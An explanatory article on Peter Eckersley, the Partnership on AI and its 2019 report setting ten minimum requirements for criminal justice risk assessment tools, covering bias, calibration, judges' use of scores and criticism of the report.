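# Peter Eckersley at the Partnership on AI and its report on criminal justice risk assessment

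## Eckersley, the Partnership on AI and risk scores in US courts

Peter Eckersley (1978–2022) was an Australian computer scientist who directed research at the Partnership on AI from 2018 to 2020. The Partnership is a nonprofit coalition of technology companies, civil society groups and academic laboratories. In April 2019 it published a report on the risk assessment tools that US courts use, especially when deciding whom to jail before trial. These tools are statistical models or scoring rules that estimate how likely a person is to miss court, face arrest again or reoffend. The Partnership set ten minimum requirements for the tools and said these were "largely unfulfilled".

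Eckersley came to the subject from internet privacy. He joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco, in 2006 and rose to Chief Computer Scientist. In *Peter Eckersley*, EFF credits him with a central role in building free privacy tools, including Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections.

The Partnership on AI (2018) announced Eckersley as its first Director of Research on 10 September 2018. He was to lead work on best practices for AI research and products, covering fairness and inclusiveness as well as safety and robustness. He would do some of this work with staff and some with member organisations. His research interests already included recidivism prediction (predicting who will reoffend), self-driving vehicles, military AI and the problem of turning ethical concerns into mathematical constraints.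 He also wrote on objective functions, the quantities that designers build AI systems to maximise or minimise. In *Peter Eckersley, may his memory be a blessing*, his former colleague Seth Schoen (2022) recalled his lasting interest in economics and moral philosophy.

The Partnership on AI added 21 people to its staff in 2019, according to its *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020). Its in-house research programme, PAI Labs, worked on fairness in machine learning, the explanation of model outputs and safe behaviour in high-stakes settings. Eckersley left in 2020. His *About Peter Eckersley* lists the post among his past roles but gives no date or reason for his departure. In 2021 he co-founded the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and the economy.

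### The Partnership on AI

The organisation dates from September 2016. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft supported it in its early years with multi-year grants. According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the bylaws require the board to have as many directors from nonprofits as from companies. The directors approve the overall research plan but do not decide what a particular project concludes, even when a conclusion runs against a founding company's profit interests.

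The main corporate donations to the Partnership on AI come as general operating support, which the law treats as charitable giving and which the donor does not earmark for a project. These rules make it hard for a donor to buy a chosen finding, but they do less about the gradual pressure on any organisation that needs its donors to give again next year. The Partnership has also listed the Ford, Knight, MacArthur and Sloan foundations among its funders, and MacArthur gave it $800,000 in 2020. In 2025 companies supplied 53 per cent of its revenue and philanthropies 47 per cent, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

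The Partnership's membership is broader than its list of founders. VentureBeat reported that it had more than 80 members when the report came out, over half of them nonprofits. They included the American Civil Liberties Union, Human Rights Watch and Eckersley's former employer, EFF. Staff convene the members, gather their text and objections, and publish in the Partnership's name. The Partnership says members contribute but "never individually dictate".

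A position reached this way usually covers what a civil liberties group and a software company can both accept. On risk assessment tools, members agreed on a good deal of criticism of existing products, but not on whether better ones could ever justify jailing someone. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, complaining that civil society's role was shrinking and that its own membership had not changed the companies' attitudes.

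### Bail, jail and the risk score

Pretrial detention means holding an accused person in jail before trial. Many US courts make release depend on cash bail, a sum the defendant puts up as security for returning to court, so people who can't afford it stay in jail. *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the criminal justice news site The Appeal, describes how a growing number of cities, counties and states came to see this as unjust. They needed another way to decide whom to release, and many turned to risk assessment tools.

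*AI in Pre Trial Risk Assessment* (2020) notes that the outcomes of most interest before trial are usually a missed court date and a new arrest. Most tools use court and demographic records and a questionnaire that a court official goes through with the defendant. Criminal history, employment, schooling and family circumstances may all affect the score. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool from the philanthropy now named Arnold Ventures, uses only the records.

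The developer has to settle how much each fact should weigh. The usual method starts with a large table of past defendants, one row for each person, with their facts in most of the columns and the later outcome in the last: whether police arrested them again within two years, for instance. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that best reproduce the last column. Suppose that a tool uses only age and prior arrests, and that the procedure is logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. With invented weights, the result might look like this:

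s = −1 − (0.04 × age) + (0.3 × prior arrests)

probability of rearrest = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A 25-year-old with three prior arrests gets s = −1.1, a probability of about 25 per cent. A 45-year-old with the same number of arrests gets s = −1.9, or about 13 per cent. Each score is calculated by applying weights based on other people's behaviour to the defendant's own age and arrest record.

Most tools show the judge a risk band instead of a percentage. Some set the bands by thresholds. With cut-offs at 15 and 30 per cent, the younger defendant in the example is "medium risk" and the older one "low risk". The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* explains that other tools use deciles, from 1 for the lowest-scoring tenth of people to 10 for the highest.

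A decile is a rank, and a high rank can go with a modest probability. Other risk bands can mislead in the same way. The pretrial tool in the federal courts has five levels. According to The Appeal, fewer than 20 per cent of people at level 5 face a new criminal charge while on release, though a judge might suppose that they are almost certain to offend.

Reformers had good reasons to want such tools. The United States locks people up at extremely high rates by international and historical standards. A judge with complete discretion may also be prejudiced against a defendant, and nobody can easily check. A formula gives the same result for the same facts, and outsiders can test it if its owner lets them see it. Advocates expected lower costs and fewer needless detentions. "The use of these tools wasn't motivated by animus," Alice Xiang, a research scientist at the Partnership, told VentureBeat.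 She described them as an attempt to reform "very broken systems".

Some research supported the hope. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on five years of New York City arrest data and simulated using it in place of judges to make bail decisions. In the simulation, pretrial incarceration fell by 40 per cent with no effect on crime rates, as The Appeal recounts. But judges still make the decisions in real courtrooms. After Kentucky adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2013, pretrial detention there dropped steeply at first. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that the drop was short-lived and that racial disparities in release grew, largely because judges in white, rural areas raised their release rates more than judges elsewhere.

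Promoters often advertised the tools as free of bias. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), examined that claim. ProPublica had already challenged it in 2016 with an analysis of scores from a Florida county.

### S.B. 10 and the First Step Act

By 2018 legislators had begun to require risk assessment tools rather than just permit them. California's Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), the California Bail Reform Act, would end money bail in the state and require courts to use the tools in pretrial detention decisions. This law prompted the Partnership's work, which later widened to the whole country.

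S.B. 10 was not in force when the report appeared. A referendum on the law had qualified for the 2020 ballot in January 2019, which put it on hold until voters could decide. The Partnership on AI noted this in a footnote, and added in the web edition that the bail bonds industry had funded the repeal measure. That industry charges defendants a fee to post their bail, so it stood to lose its California business.

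Some of the press missed that S.B. 10 was on hold. Vanian (2019) reported in the Fortune article *Law Enforcement Shouldn’t Rely Entirely on A.I. to Decide Whether to Detain* that the law would go into effect in October, but VentureBeat reported that it would be on the ballot in 2020.

The First Step Act of 2018 concerns people already in federal prison. It required the Attorney General to review existing risk assessment tools, recommend programmes that reduce reoffending, and release a new "risk and needs" assessment system by July 2019, about three months after the Partnership published its report. The Attorney General could use existing tools to build the system. "Needs" refers to services that might help a prisoner stay out of trouble later.

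Under S.B. 10, a score would influence whether someone who has not been convicted is detained, whereas under the First Step Act it influences how the prison system manages people already sentenced. The Partnership focused on the first use but held that many of its concerns also apply to sentencing, probation and parole.

### How the Partnership made the report

The report came out on 26 April 2019 and lists no individual authors. Partnership staff and many member organisations wrote it, and members of a working group on fairness, transparency and accountability made the largest outside contribution. Around 30 to 40 partner organisations suggested changes or wrote text. Xiang told VentureBeat that the Partnership deliberately chose criminal justice for this first research report because the decisions concern people's liberty and the government makes them.

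The contributors consulted the Partnership's expert members, reviewed the research literature and looked up public information on the tools in use, but ran no new experiment. They did not rank named products, and could not have graded them fully because most had too little public information to check them against all ten requirements. VentureBeat reported that the document names no companies, which is nearly right, but a footnote identifies COMPAS, a commercial tool from Equivant, as the source of some sample questions.

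The report's evidence is existing research and the judgement of experts. The experts agreed almost unanimously that current tools were not ready to help decide on detention without an individualized hearing, in which a judge considers evidence about one particular defendant. They did not agree on whether any future tool could justly do so. The Partnership on AI's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), said policymakers could either avoid the tools altogether in decisions to incarcerate or find ways to meet the requirements through a future standard-setting process.

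The opening page carries a disclaimer that the text should not be read as the view of any specific member. The Partnership presented it as an effort to set down what AI researchers in general widely believe. That is hard to establish through consultation, the method it used, without polling the field. Xiang also declined to tell VentureBeat which organisations had contributed directly, so outsiders cannot see how many of the 30 to 40 were companies, or which of them objected to which points.

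Despite the disclaimer, journalists attributed the report to tech companies or to Eckersley. Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Firms Come Out Against Police Use of AI Algorithms* (2019) credited it to the companies and described the technology as a police tool, though its main users are courts. In a remembrance for The Markup after Eckersley's death in 2022, Julia Angwin, who had led the ProPublica investigation, wrote that "his report" had outlined the ten requirements.

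Angwin's phrase is natural from a friend, but it overstates his authorship. Eckersley himself used the plural, writing in *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, a page on his personal website, that "we convened" a group of data scientists, social scientists and lawyers from technology companies and civil society. He endorsed the outcome there and added that most of the available tools failed most of the requirements. As research director he clearly had a leading part in the project, but no passage in the report carries his name.

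Others also spoke for the report. The Partnership on AI quoted three people in its press release: Xiang, Logan Koepke of the policy group Upturn and Andi Peng of Microsoft Research. Koepke said there that, to Upturn's knowledge, no US jurisdiction came close to meeting the ten requirements. Xiang told VentureBeat that no available tool met them.

Eckersley's own views are clearest in his interview with Vanian. He said that the members did not oppose data-driven tools in criminal justice as such, but that if courts were ever to use them appropriately, "the use shouldn't be to decide to detain or continue to detain a person". The Partnership's principle was narrower, that courts should not detain people on the basis of these tools alone. Taken literally, Eckersley's remark rules out using a score even as one factor in a decision to jail someone, but a single remark to a reporter is weak evidence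 that he firmly disagreed with the Partnership. He suggested that courts could instead use a tool to flag defendants who seem likely to miss court, who may have no car, and arrange a ride for them.

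## The ten minimum requirements and the reasons for them

The Partnership on AI sorted its ten requirements into three groups. Requirements 1 to 3 concern the predictions, 4 to 6 cover how people interpret them, and 7 to 10 address how governments oversee the tools. The reasoning depends on distinguishing accuracy, validity and bias.

### Accuracy, validity and bias

Accuracy is the share of a model's predictions that match the data. Developers usually test the model on records they have set aside, so that it can't succeed by memorising the answers. High accuracy can still be worthless when the outcome is rare. If 1 per cent of people will commit a violent crime, a model that predicts nobody will is 99 per cent accurate but identifies none of the people who do.

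Researchers therefore often report a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a systematic review that found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The tools therefore predict better than guessing, but in roughly three in ten pairs of one person who reoffends and one who does not, they rank the two in the wrong order.

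A score is valid if it reflects the real-world outcome it is said to measure, in the setting where a court uses it. A tool can match its data closely and still be invalid, because the data are wrong or because the court is asking a different question. A score that accurately predicts rearrest before trial may be inaccurate when used after conviction or in another state. The Partnership on AI wanted tools validated separately for each outcome and each setting.

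Researchers are still asking what the scores measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) raises the question of whether recidivism models do more than flag young defendants. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, age was the strongest predictor of a higher score. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high rating, after adjustment for criminal history, later offending, race and sex. Age may well predict reoffending, but a judge already knows the defendant's age without a score.

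The Partnership on AI mostly used "bias" to mean that predicted probabilities are systematically too high or too low for a particular group. A model can be right on average across the whole population and still be biased for some groups. Unfairness can also exist without statistical bias. If poor public transport makes people in one neighbourhood miss court more often, a tool may predict this correctly, but the remedy is better transport.

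### Requirement 1: data that measure the right thing

Training data must measure what the tool claims to predict. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but no database records who commits crimes, only who is arrested or convicted. The gap between crimes and these records varies by offence. Banks report nearly every robbery, for example, while police arrest black Americans for marijuana possession far more often than white Americans, although the two groups use the drug at similar rates. A model trained on arrests therefore partly reflects where the police look for crime.

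The Partnership on AI proposed reweighting the data with an independent source, the National Crime Victimization Survey. The survey records crimes that a sample of people say they experienced, whether or not they told the police. It found that 52 per cent of violent victimisations between 2006 and 2010 went unreported. If victims' descriptions imply that two groups commit equal numbers of assaults, but the files contain twice as many assault arrests from one group, a developer could count each of that group's arrests at half weight when training the model.

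Real cases are harder than this invented one. Victim surveys cover only crimes with a victim who saw the offender, so they can't correct data on drug arrests. Surveys that ask people about their own offending might fill some of the gap. Developers would also need a way, acceptable to statisticians, to tell whether the reweighted data were closer to the truth. The Partnership knew of no tool built like this and concluded that a proper standard would require major new data collection, preferably in each jurisdiction. Some members doubted that anyone could collect enough. The Partnership also acknowledged research in which surveys and arrest records showed similar group differences for some crimes in some places. The correction might be small in those cases, but the Partnership still wanted developers to check openly.

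Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that validation studies still rely mainly on rearrests and new convictions. They trust results for missed court dates more, since these depend less on policing. But records of missed court dates also need more detail, because they rarely distinguish a defendant who fled from one who had a family emergency.

Policing can distort a tool's inputs as well as its outcomes. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, modelled two groups with the same 3 per cent rate of violent reoffending. Among people who would not offend, each of ten recorded risk factors was present in 15 per cent of the less policed group and 35 per cent of the more policed group. The same scoring rule was correct for 64 per cent of the people it flagged in the less policed group and 11 per cent in the more policed group. These figures depend on simplified assumptions, especially that future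 offenders look identical in both groups. When Pollanen relaxed that assumption, the gap narrowed from about sixfold to fivefold.

### Requirement 2: bias in the model

Accurate data can also produce a biased model if they leave out a relevant cause, a problem statisticians call omitted variable bias. The Partnership on AI gave the example of a car insurer that records night driving and accidents but has no data on parties or drinking. Some people often drive to parties, so they drive at night and sometimes drive drunk. The insurer's model links night driving to more crashes, and the insurer charges all night drivers a higher premium, including people who work night shifts.

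A tool can still be racially biased after race is deleted from its inputs, because other inputs can stand in for it. The sample questions for COMPAS include how many of a person's friends have been arrested and whether friends or family in the neighbourhood have been victims of crime, and in the United States the answers correlate with race. Leaving out a protected trait, such as sex, can even introduce bias. ProPublica found that 47.5 per cent of women whom COMPAS rated high risk in Broward County, Florida, reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men with the same rating. The company sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

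Requirement 2 is that developers measure and reduce bias. They could equalise false positive rates, so that people who do not reoffend are equally likely to be labelled high-risk in every group. They could aim for calibration within groups, so that a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in each. Or they could model the causes of reoffending and use only the causal paths they judge legitimate, which requires considerable knowledge of those causes.

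Calibration and equal false positive rates usually conflict. For example, a tool might give a high or low score to each person in two groups of 100 people. If 60 per cent of people with a high score and 10 per cent of people with a low score reoffend in both groups, the tool is calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 80 people: 48 reoffend, 32 do not | 20 people: 12 reoffend, 8 do not |
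| Low score | 20 people: 2 reoffend, 18 do not | 80 people: 8 reoffend, 72 do not |
| Base rate | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is more than six times as likely to get a high score as such a person in group B. The developer cannot avoid this while keeping the two scores' meanings. If h is the share of a group with a high score, calibration requires that

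0.6h + 0.1(1 − h) = base rate

The share of people with high scores, h, is 0.8 at a base rate of 50 per cent and 0.2 at 20 per cent. Group A's larger share of high scores produces more false positives among a smaller number of people who do not reoffend.

Suppose the developer tries to repair this by moving 60 of group A's 80 high scorers, chosen at random, to the low score. The false positive rate falls from 64 to 16 per cent. But 38 of the 80 people in group A who now have a low score, or 47.5 per cent, will reoffend, while the rate for low scorers in group B is still 10 per cent. A judge would then need to know the defendant's group to interpret the score.

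The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, because calibration then requires the same split in both groups. It also disappears if prediction is perfect, because there are no false positives. Real tools have more than two scores, which gives developers some room to equalise one kind of error. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that, unless base rates match, an imperfect tool cannot give both groups the same true positive rate, the same false positive rate and the same share of high-risk predictions that are correct.

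The dispute over COMPAS followed this pattern. ProPublica compared defendants' scores with their arrests over the next two years, counting medium and high scores together as "higher risk". Of the defendants labelled higher risk, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so the label was almost equally predictive for both groups. But among those who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had been labelled higher risk. ProPublica's tables imply that about 51 per cent of all black defendants and 39 per cent of all white defendants reoffended.

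In *Response to ProPublica*, the company behind the tool (then Northpointe, later equivant) rejected the finding of racial bias. It alleged technical errors and argued that the scores had predictive parity, meaning that the same label carries about the same risk for each race. Scores can have predictive parity and still have different false positive rates by race. Predictive parity matters to a judge who has to interpret a score, and the false positive rate matters to a defendant who would not have reoffended. The Partnership on AI advised against tools that do extremely badly on either measure. Both measures treat arrests as an accurate record of crime, so neither can detect the distortion that Requirement 1 addresses.

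The Partnership misreported one figure about COMPAS. It said that black defendants were 77 per cent more likely than white defendants to receive higher risk scores, after controlling for prior crimes, future recidivism, age and gender. ProPublica gave that figure only for the violent recidivism score. The figure for general recidivism was 45 per cent, and the ProPublica article that the Partnership cited makes the same distinction. The error exaggerates the racial gap in the general score, but the argument about false positives does not depend on it.

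*Efficiency vs. Equity* (Atkinson and Casagrande, 2026) reviewed 56 studies and found that 79 per cent concluded that AI risk tools can or do contribute to bias. The most commonly cited causes were historical court records and inputs that correlate with protected traits, which Requirements 1 and 2 address. But many of the studies reanalyse the same data from Broward County, Florida, so their findings are not all independent.

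### Requirement 3: separate scores for separate risks

In 2019 many pretrial tools gave a single score for the risk that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. These outcomes have different causes. A parent without childcare may miss a hearing but pose no danger to anyone, and a text message or a lift might be enough to help. A defendant who is likely to commit violence calls for a different response, and a judge can't distinguish the two from a combined score. Many jurisdictions also allow detention for only one of these risks, so using a combined score may break local law.

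The PSA largely meets this requirement. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime separately, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violence. But *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a further step, in which a local formula combines the three results with other information into a single recommendation on cash bail. This step can blur the distinction between the risks.

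### Requirements 4 and 5: meaning and uncertainty

Requirement 4 is that users must be able to understand a prediction and how the tool reached it. The federal pretrial tool does not meet this requirement because its top risk level is easily misread. The Partnership on AI cited a study in which only 35 per cent of defendants at that level missed court or were rearrested before trial.

Requirement 5 is that tools should show how uncertain their estimates are. Two defendants may each have an estimated 60 per cent risk of reoffending, but the data may support a range of 55 to 65 per cent for one and 30 to 90 per cent for the other. Reporting only "60 per cent" or "high risk" would hide this difference. Developers can estimate the range by retraining the model on many resampled versions of its data and measuring how much the estimate varies. This captures the effect of a small sample but not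 of biased arrest records, since every resample repeats the bias.

Even with a narrow range, the "high risk" label would usually be wrong if the outcome is rare. Pollanen puts violent rearrest before trial at 2 to 5 per cent in most jurisdictions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 defendants will be arrested for a violent felony, and a tool flags 40 per cent of those 30 and 10 per cent of the other 970. It flags 12 people correctly and 97 wrongly, so the flag is right about 11 per cent of the time.

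This invented tool is four times as likely to flag someone who will commit a violent offense as someone who won't. For at least half of its flags to be correct, that ratio would have to be at least 0.97/0.03, or about 32. Pollanen estimates that the ratio for current tools is between 2 and 6. Rescaling the scores can't help, because it leaves people in the same order.

A defender of the tools could answer that judges detain the most dangerous people, so arrests among those released understate the true rate. Pollanen calculates that even a doubled rate of 6 per cent would require a ratio of about 16. The problem is much less severe for rearrest of any kind, which happens to 20 to 30 per cent of defendants. For violence flags, Pollanen proposes printing on each report how often the flag is correct, which would be more useful to a judge than a range around the estimate.

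### Requirement 6 and how judges use scores

Under Requirement 6, court staff would learn to enter data consistently, and judges and lawyers would learn how to interpret and challenge scores. The Partnership on AI was worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a case about the use of COMPAS at sentencing, the state's supreme court had barred judges from treating the score as decisive. It also required a written warning with each score, noting among other things that COMPAS's developer kept its weights secret and that some studies had raised concerns about minority offenders. The Partnership thought this insufficient because judges who see the same warning on every report may stop noticing it, and because it includes no guidance on how much weight to give the score.

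Evidence since then points more towards judges disregarding the tools. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw the PSA's results in only some cases. When the judge didn't see the results, their bail decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in about 30 per cent of cases. Seeing the results raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly improve the judge's ability to tell who would miss court or reoffend. Following the tool alone would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge, with more cash bail for people who would not have missed court or reoffended.

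*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial of the PSA, covering 9,855 cases in Utah, where judges were harsher than the tool. Judges who did not see the tool's results set cash bail against its recommendation to release in 52.7 per cent of all cases, compared with 46.1 per cent for judges who did see them. The tool apparently moved some decisions towards release, but judges still overrode it very often.

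Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign of automation bias in their review. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool weakened over time. In one study they describe, a minority of judges beat the algorithm by overriding it. Those who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though such an address was not a good predictor of misconduct. The research covers few tools and places, so it can't rule out excessive trust elsewhere, but it does suggest that training should also address poor reasons for ignoring a score.

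### Requirements 7 to 10: control by the public

Requirement 7 makes policymakers responsible for deciding what the tools are for, including where to set the cut-off between "medium" and "high" risk. The cut-off determines how many people go to jail, and no statistical procedure can choose it. Imai and colleagues found that whether the PSA had helped in Utah depended on values. The more heavily they weighted the harm of cash bail, the better the decisions made with the tool looked. They also point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if the court does nothing and does not estimate whether bail would change the outcome.

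Requirement 8 is that outside researchers must have access to a tool's design and training data, with safeguards for privacy, and that trade secrecy is not a valid reason to refuse. ProPublica got the Broward scores through a public records request, and by April 2019 the Partnership had counted 154 academic citations to the data.

Requirement 9 gives defendants, their lawyers and judges a permanent record of the information behind each score, so that they can reproduce the calculation and dispute mistakes. Correcting a score may not be enough if people can still use the old one. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports from Catalonia that prosecutors quoted prisoners' original high scores to oppose parole, even though staff had lowered those scores and given their reasons.

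Requirement 10 makes each jurisdiction responsible for regular, published audits overseen by an independent body, which should include statisticians, public defenders and people who have been in prison. These audits require records that courts often lack. When some of the Partnership on AI's members tried to estimate how California's new law would affect the number of people jailed before trial, they could not find adequate data on who was already being held.

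## Whether risk scores should be improved or abandoned

A court with a tool that met all ten requirements would still have to decide what to do with the scores. The Partnership on AI's general principle was that the tools "should not be used alone to make decisions to detain" people or to keep them in jail. It thought courts might reasonably use them to release more defendants automatically, given how many people the United States locks up. But it said a court that wanted to detain someone should have to give that person a prompt, individualized hearing. Many US jurisdictions already limit detention without a hearing to 24 or 48 hours.

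Under this principle, a court could release a defendant immediately on the basis of a low score, but could use a high score only to order a hearing. The score would still affect anyone who had to wait in jail for that hearing. Among Broward County defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black people higher risk about twice as often as white people. If a court automatically released only low scorers, errors like these would keep a larger share of black defendants than white defendants in jail awaiting hearings.

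Members of the Partnership disagreed about whether any future tool could justify detention without an individualized hearing. According to VentureBeat, some thought nobody could ever remove historical bias from the data, while others thought an algorithm could do better than biased judges.

The Partnership on AI's press release stated the experts' near-unanimous view of current tools more broadly than the report did. The report applied that view only to detention without an individualized hearing, while the release said the tools were not ready "for decisions to incarcerate human beings". Someone who read only the release could conclude that the experts also opposed using a score at a hearing, but the report records no such agreement.

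Eckersley came closer to that position when he told Vanian that the use of predictions "shouldn't be to decide to detain". He preferred to use them to offer help, such as a ride to court.

His proposal makes mistakes much less harmful. If a court jailed 100 people at the federal pretrial tool's highest risk level, it would jail about 65 who would not have missed court or faced another arrest. If it offered all 100 a lift instead, the mistakes would result in some unnecessary journeys. The court might not need a score at all, because the Partnership noted that reminding people of their court dates improves attendance, and a court can text a reminder to everyone.

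### Four baselines for judging a tool

Some of the disagreement about the tools comes from comparing them with different things. The Partnership on AI described four possible baselines:

- **Absolute fairness.** No institution is likely to achieve it, because the data are limited and philosophers still disagree about what fairness is.
- **The fairest tool the available data allow.** Developers may be able to build one, but only after choosing a particular measure of fairness. In practice they often end up ignoring the biases that are hardest to correct.
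- **Current practice.** A tool may be unfair in some respects and still predict better than judges, or show less prejudice.
- **Other possible reforms.** Another measure might achieve the same goals more cheaply or with less risk to civil rights.

The Partnership preferred comparing risk assessment tools with other reforms and urged legislatures and courts to do so whenever feasible. It reported that this view was widespread in all the conversations it had convened. Comparing a tool with current practice could suit officials who must buy one by law or who face political obstacles to other reforms.

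Suppose a county jails 400 of every 1,000 defendants before trial. A risk assessment tool would reduce this to 350, while court reminders and fewer arrests for minor offences would reduce it to 300 without increasing missed hearings or new crimes. In this invented case, the tool improves on current practice but is worse than the alternative.

Human Rights Watch had already proposed alternatives to risk scores, in a proposal that the Partnership quoted. Police would issue citations, which order people to appear in court, instead of arresting them for minor offences. People accused of more serious crimes would get a hearing with a lawyer and rules of evidence, at which prosecutors would have to show a specific danger.

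Comparing a tool with other reforms is harder than comparing it with last year's figures, because a county rarely has good evidence about a reform it hasn't tried. A county can also adopt a tool together with other reforms, such as court reminders, so the useful test is often whether the tool adds anything to them. *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) reported no evidence that the tools made the public less safe, but it was unclear whether they typically produced large and lasting reductions in jailing. Other measures that didn't need a risk score had empirical support.

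### Judging individuals by group data

Better results from risk scores would not answer every objection to them. The Partnership on AI wanted courts to consider whether it is right, in principle, to take away one person's liberty because of how other people behaved.

The Partnership called predicting individual behaviour from group data the ecological fallacy. Statisticians usually reserve that term for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages, such as assuming that a person is rich because they live in a rich district. Developers train risk assessment tools on the records of individuals, so the term fits poorly, but the moral question of judging a person by group data remains. If 30 per cent of past defendants with a certain record were rearrested, a 30 per cent score may be perfectly calibrated, but the judge still doesn't know whether this defendant resembles those who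 were rearrested or those who weren't.

Defendants have a constitutional right to a sentence based on their own conduct. In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court noted that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision could get a medium or high violence score without ever having committed a violent offence. This right does not transfer directly to pretrial detention, because detention concerns future conduct. On detention, the Partnership quoted Upturn and other civil rights groups, who argued that the fact that a defendant belongs to a higher-risk group does not show that jail is the only reasonable way to protect the public or bring that defendant back to court.

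Judges also generalise from past defendants, and nobody can check how they do it because they rely on memory. The objection therefore applies to judges as well as formulas. But at a hearing a defendant can present facts that the tool never used, such as a new job or a hospital stay that explains a missed court date, and can propose a condition short of jail. This supports the Partnership's demand for a hearing, but it doesn't prove that a judge must ignore the score there.

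### Ochigame's criticism

Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued in The Intercept in 2019 that the Partnership's approach helped technology companies avoid stricter laws. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) reprinted the article.

Ochigame began with the companies' interests. Governments can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict or ban it. He argued that companies resist bans, and that large ones may even prefer mild rules to none because they can afford specialists to comply with them.

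His next premise was that a list of minimum requirements presents a political question, whether courts may jail people based on a prediction, as a technical question about how to improve the prediction. A Media Lab colleague wrote in an internal email that the Partnership's draft treated the issue as one that could be "solved with better data sets".

Ochigame also argued that nonprofit and academic members made a corporate body look legitimate without controlling it. Another colleague wrote that no nonprofit, including the American Civil Liberties Union and MIT, had "any power" in the Partnership. Ochigame concluded that work of this kind steers governments towards adjusting controversial technologies rather than banning them.

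His evidence concerns a joint statement on S.B. 10 that the Partnership prepared in late 2018, several months before its report. In November its staff asked academic members to contribute to the statement, which was for the Judicial Council of California, the body that makes policy for the state's courts. The council's *Criminal Procedure* (2018) had invited comments by 14 December on draft rules for the scores.

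Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the draft in December. The staff responded by adding to the draft that many experts thought it unjust to detain anyone on a score alone, without an individualized hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession" and urged the Media Lab to leave the Partnership. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained privately that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say" against using unreliable algorithms, but the lab stayed.

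The emails are good evidence that some members thought the draft too weak, but weaker evidence of why it was weak. As Ochigame acknowledged, none of the major companies in the Partnership sold pretrial tools, so banning them would have cost those companies little. The companies may have worried that a ban would set a precedent for facial recognition, a much larger market in which several of them worked. Ochigame described Microsoft's lobbying for bias tests instead of a ban on facial recognition, but the emails he quoted about bail do not link that lobbying to the draft. He attributed the draft to the Partnership's staff in general, so the draft is not evidence of what Eckersley himself wrote or wanted.

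The Partnership on AI's press release for the April 2019 report repeats, almost word for word, the added sentence about hearings and the list of topics that Ochigame quoted from the separate 2018 statement. His objection to presenting the issue as a set of requirements therefore also applies to the report.

The report is much harder to read as an endorsement of the tools. The Partnership on AI found that no existing tool would meet properly set standards. It said courts could stop using the tools in detention decisions until the problems with them were solved, and argued that this need not slow reform. It added that many members had a worry close to Ochigame's, that standards designed to be "easy to meet" would let governments keep using the tools without considering other reforms.

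Groups that opposed any use of the tools also wrote standards for them. In Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, a civil rights coalition recalled its earlier statement that courts should not use the tools before trial. That statement also offered principles for reducing the harm where governments used them anyway. A list of requirements is therefore not by itself a sign of corporate influence.

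Nonprofit members could also take stronger positions in their own names. Human Rights Watch (2018) objected that S.B. 10 gave judges unchecked discretion and relied on risk profiles, and it found no meaningful safeguards in the draft rules. EFF asked the Judicial Council for "meaningful restrictions" on the tools. But the Partnership's own statement was milder, and Ochigame objected to the use of its members' reputations to support it.

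### Arnold Ventures and other defenders of the tools

Four days after the report came out, Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), welcomed it. Its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) agreed with the report's "list of principles" and pointed out that Arnold Ventures had published the PSA's factors and formula, paid for research, and stressed training and judges' discretion. The statement did not mention the report's finding that no existing tool would meet proper standards.

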